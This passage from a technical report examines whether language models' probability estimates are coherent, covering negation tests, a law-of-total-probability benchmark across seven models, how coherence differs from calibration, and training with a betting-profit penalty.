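Qwen's written numbers had fewer violations of the rule larger than 0.1 than Jev's did, but those violations were much larger. Qwen's first-token probabilities often gave low probabilities to both a statement and its negation. For example, they averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". Both readouts come from the same model, so much of the incoherence must come from the readout.

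Li and colleagues considered three other explanations for Jev's lead over the first-token readout:

- **Confidence.** A system that answers near 0 or 1 has less room to break the rule. On the 253 pairs where both systems gave the label a similar probability, the average violation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen.
- **Repeat noise.** Jev's answers vary slightly when the same question is repeated. A perfectly coherent system with that much noise would show a violation of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's. Averaging two answers to each question lowered Jev's violation only from 0.064 to 0.063.
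- **Double negation.** A model may misread "not contradiction", because the label is itself negative. Without such labels, Jev's violation was 0.057 and Qwen's was 0.385.

They did not test how much Jev's answers change when a question is reworded without a negation. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here, yet Jev's estimates for the two differed by 0.060 on average, so some of its negation error may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Qwen also answered without reasoning first, so the comparison may not hold for models that reason.

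Jev did worse on sets of options that cover every possibility. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but Jev's summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Jev's average probability per label was therefore 0.380, which is 0.047 above the correct average of 1/3. This excess also accounts for most of Jev's tendency to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to more than 1. Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels summed to 0.71.

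Pulling estimates toward 0.5 would explain part of Jev's pattern. The estimates for the three labels would then sum to more than 1, while those for "X" and "either Y or Z" would still sum to 1. Jev's average for the second sum was 1.004. But Jev also gave estimates as low as 0.01, so it can't be pulling all its estimates toward 0.5 by the same proportion.

Jev's yes-or-no estimate for a label differed from its multiple-choice estimate by 0.091 on average. Rescaling the three yes-or-no estimates to sum to 1 did not reduce the difference. A developer should therefore not compare a probability from one format with a threshold chosen using the other. Asking all ten questions in a single request helped GPT-OSS-120B but not Jev.

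### The law of total probability

LawZero's proposed Predictor would sometimes answer a question by averaging over possible explanations, which works only if the average matches its direct answer. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether the two already match in seven current models.

In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its record. Separate prompts ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

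$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307$$

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the average computed from its other answers, and measured the gap in log-odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He asked some items in three wordings to separate incoherence from sensitivity to wording. He treated a gap as persistent if it stayed across wordings and as noise if it changed. The table shows 95% intervals in parentheses.

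| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Noise from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

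The test had no pass mark. The estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to satisfying the law, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku had substantial persistent gaps. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap because the persistent measure squares the gaps, giving more weight to the few items where DeepSeek was far off. The test found no persistent incoherence in Grok or GLM, but the intervals are too wide to rule it out.

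All seven models did well on simple items that stated every probability, which mostly required calculation. They had more trouble when the context used words such as "usually" and the claim had several parts. On those items, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't help; GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

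A large gap between the two answers is a sign of error. When Gemini's answers differed by more than 0.5, its direct answer was off by 1.68 on average, compared with 0.41 when they differed by less than 0.1. This is partly because two answers that disagree can't both be right. But we can't tell from the gap alone which answer is more accurate. When the gap was above 0.5, the computed average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

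### Why coherence and calibration come apart

Li and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy every rule in their test while conveying nothing about any item, by answering 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question about its complement. It would also be perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the three labels applies to each item. A coherent system can be badly wrong, too. If a model consistently treated the Earth as flat, a bettor could not guarantee a profit by betting against its probabilities.

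A system can also be calibrated without being coherent. Forecaster A, from the section on scoring, was perfectly calibrated despite always saying 0.4. A would also say 0.4 for the negation of each proposition, so the two probabilities would sum to 0.8 instead of 1. The calibration test didn't detect this because it included only one proposition from each pair.

Reducing a model's calibration error may not make its probabilities more coherent. When Matta and colleagues had Llama 3 8B reason step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, but the average difference in its confidence between two wordings of a question fell only from 0.498 to 0.488. Reasoning did reduce the average violation of the product rule, from 0.244 to 0.144, so calibration error and incoherence aren't entirely separate.

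They also compared two-step questions with easier versions that supplied the answer to the first step. A 30B Qwen model was less confident on the easier version 31% of the time. They measured confidence as the share of 16 tries that gave the same answer, which can have a standard error of up to 12 percentage points, so some of these reversals are probably chance. When the model wrote its confidence instead, there were far fewer violations, but mainly because nearly all the numbers were close to 1, and a model that is always certain can look coherent because 1 × 1 = 1.

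### Training for coherence

In theory, making estimates coherent always improves the Brier score. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a version of this result. If $q$ is a list of incoherent estimates and $\pi(q)$ is the nearest coherent list, then for every possible outcome $\omega$

$$\|\pi(q)-\omega\|^2\le\|q-\omega\|^2-\|q-\pi(q)\|^2$$

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Using that pair instead reduces the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false.

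But the guarantee covers only the total. If the claim is true, moving its estimate from 0.7 to 0.55 makes that estimate worse, and the total improves only because the negation's estimate improves by more. The gain is also tiny when the pair's sum is already close to 1. Jev's pairs miss 1 by 0.064 on average, and correcting a miss of that size gains about 0.001 per proposition.

This may be why such corrections have had disappointing results. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. Its forecasts were more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but not under other rules, and they were no more accurate. Adjusting all the estimates together can make a good forecast worse if the related estimates are worse than the original one.

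Training could instead change how the model makes its estimates. Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary pretraining can produce incoherence even when it works perfectly. Suppose one author asserts a claim and another denies it. The first wrote 70% of the formal text, and the second wrote 70% of the informal text. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. A bettor could profit by buying bets on the claim at 0.3 and selling them at 0.7. More text of the same kind would not help, because the training never compares the two answers.

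Dragonevskiy therefore trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on true-or-false facts with an added penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. The bets covered statements and their negations, and the same question in two formats, one Russian and one English. With only this penalty added, two of the four runs went wrong. The model could avoid losing bets by answering 0.5 to everything, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

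Adding a Brier term for propositions with known answers mostly solved this. Over ten runs, the median guaranteed profit on negations was 0.0015, against 0.282 for models trained only on the facts. The average profit from disagreement between the two formats was 0.041, against 0.116. Training with the Brier term but no betting penalty lowered the profit on negations to 0.118 and did not improve agreement between the formats, so the betting penalty produced most of the improvement.

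Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with the penalty and 83.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The training made the model more coherent but did not measurably change its accuracy. It was less reliable on a 7B model, where accuracy fell to 51% in one of four runs, though this did not happen in four further runs with different weights for the two penalties. The test questions used much the same templates as the training questions, so it isn't known whether the improvement in coherence extends to ordinary text.
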